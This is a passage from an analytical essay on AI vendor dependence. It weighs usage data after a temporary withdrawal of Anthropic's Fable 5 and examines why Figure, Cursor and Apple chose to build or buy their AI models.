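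Vercel's *AI Gateway production index July 2026* (2026) reports that Fable 5 received more than a fifth as many requests as Opus 4.8 in its first four days on the company's gateway. But nobody could build much around a model in that time, and Gartner also thought the short availability had limited the harm. The withdrawal is therefore better evidence about sudden loss of supply than about co-adaptation, which takes longer to develop. Customers could also switch to another Claude model without leaving Anthropic.

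*Quantitative Analysis* used OpenRouter data to argue that Anthropic lost customers to GLM, a family of open models from the Chinese company Z.ai. These are some of the weekly shares of prompt tokens, in percent:

| Supplier | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 28.9 | 24.5 | 25.3 | 22.1 |
| Anthropic | 19.1 | 20.7 | 17.7 | 17.6 |
| MiniMax | 12.0 | 15.6 | 11.6 | 11.3 |
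| OpenAI | 3.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| GLM | 0 | 0 | 4.7 | 6.7 |

Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 percentage points from its peak, but MiniMax lost 4.3 points over the same weeks without any government order. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, so GLM would probably have gained users anyway. GLM's rise is smaller than the weekly figures suggest, because they seem to count only the new model. In the daily figures from the same post, GLM as a whole rose from about 2% to 7%. Anthropic's total usage in the last week was still more than a fifth higher than in the week before Fable 5 came out, although the market had grown faster.

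The daily figures show how quickly some work can move between models. Usage of the older GLM-5.1 rose from 50 billion tokens on June 15 to 345 billion on June 17, then fell to 31 billion by June 20 as GLM-5.2 replaced it. Developers might have been trying both models, or software might have been choosing between them automatically. Either way, users can't have done much to adapt their systems in so few days.

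Anthropic restored access on July 1, after 19 days, though Amazon was still working to bring Fable 5 back to its own cloud service, according to Info-Tech's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, *Financial Times*, 2026) reported that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June and then recovered. By late August, Fable 5 accounted for only about 11% of spending on Anthropic's products among 70,000 companies, and the cheaper Opus 5 had overtaken it within a month of Opus 5's release. Analysts and investors attributed Fable 5's low share mainly to its high price and to older models being good enough for most work. Ramp's economist said the data-retention rules had also discouraged buyers.

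Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans soon after the model returned and charge for it separately, but it postponed the change more than once. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) attributed one of these delays to GPT-5.6 Sol, a comparable model from OpenAI. Anthropic would have had less reason to wait if its customers couldn't switch to another supplier.

### Figure, Cursor and Apple

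Figure, which makes humanoid robots, ended its partnership with OpenAI in February 2025, about a year after announcing it. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, argued that a robot company can't outsource its AI any more than it can outsource its hardware. About two weeks later, Figure introduced Helix, which has two neural components. A model with 7 billion weights interprets images and instructions several times a second and passes a learned vector to a much smaller network, which controls the robot's upper body 200 times a second. Figure trained the two jointly, passing gradients from the smaller network back into the larger one.

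Of the three cases, this one is closest to what the theory predicts. The components exchange private codes instead of text, and each new robot or task may require more joint training. However, the larger component started as another company's openly released model, so Figure needed to own its copy of the weights but not the company that first produced them. Competition may have mattered too, since OpenAI was reportedly considering its own humanoid robot.

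Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its own models and resells those of other companies. In October 2025 it released Composer, a coding model trained by reinforcement learning to use the editor's own search, editing and command-line tools. Cursor said it built Composer mainly because programmers wanted a capable model fast enough to use interactively, and it described Composer as about four times faster than models of similar ability. The training fitted the model to the editor, so co-adaptation was part of the design.

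But Cursor continued to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the same editor, and its harness evidently works well with them, so fit can't have been its only reason for training Composer. Composer also reduces what Cursor pays suppliers, two of which, OpenAI and Anthropic, sell competing coding tools. Like Figure, Cursor later saved much of the cost of training a general model by starting from open weights. Composer 2, released in March 2026, was built on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

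Apple moved in the other direction. It designs its own processors, devices and operating systems to work closely together, and had trained its own language models for several years. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Google's Gemini. Apple said it chose Google's technology after evaluating the alternatives and finding it the most capable foundation. Neither company mentioned joint training as a reason.

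Apple's choice suggests that a large gap in quality can outweigh the benefits of building everything in-house. Apple may also have limited the risk of hold-up by continuing to run its AI features on its own devices and private cloud servers, as the two companies said it would. It would still depend on Google for later versions of the models. If the companies disagreed about terms, Apple could base its next models on another company's, but it would have to repeat the work of adapting them to its devices.
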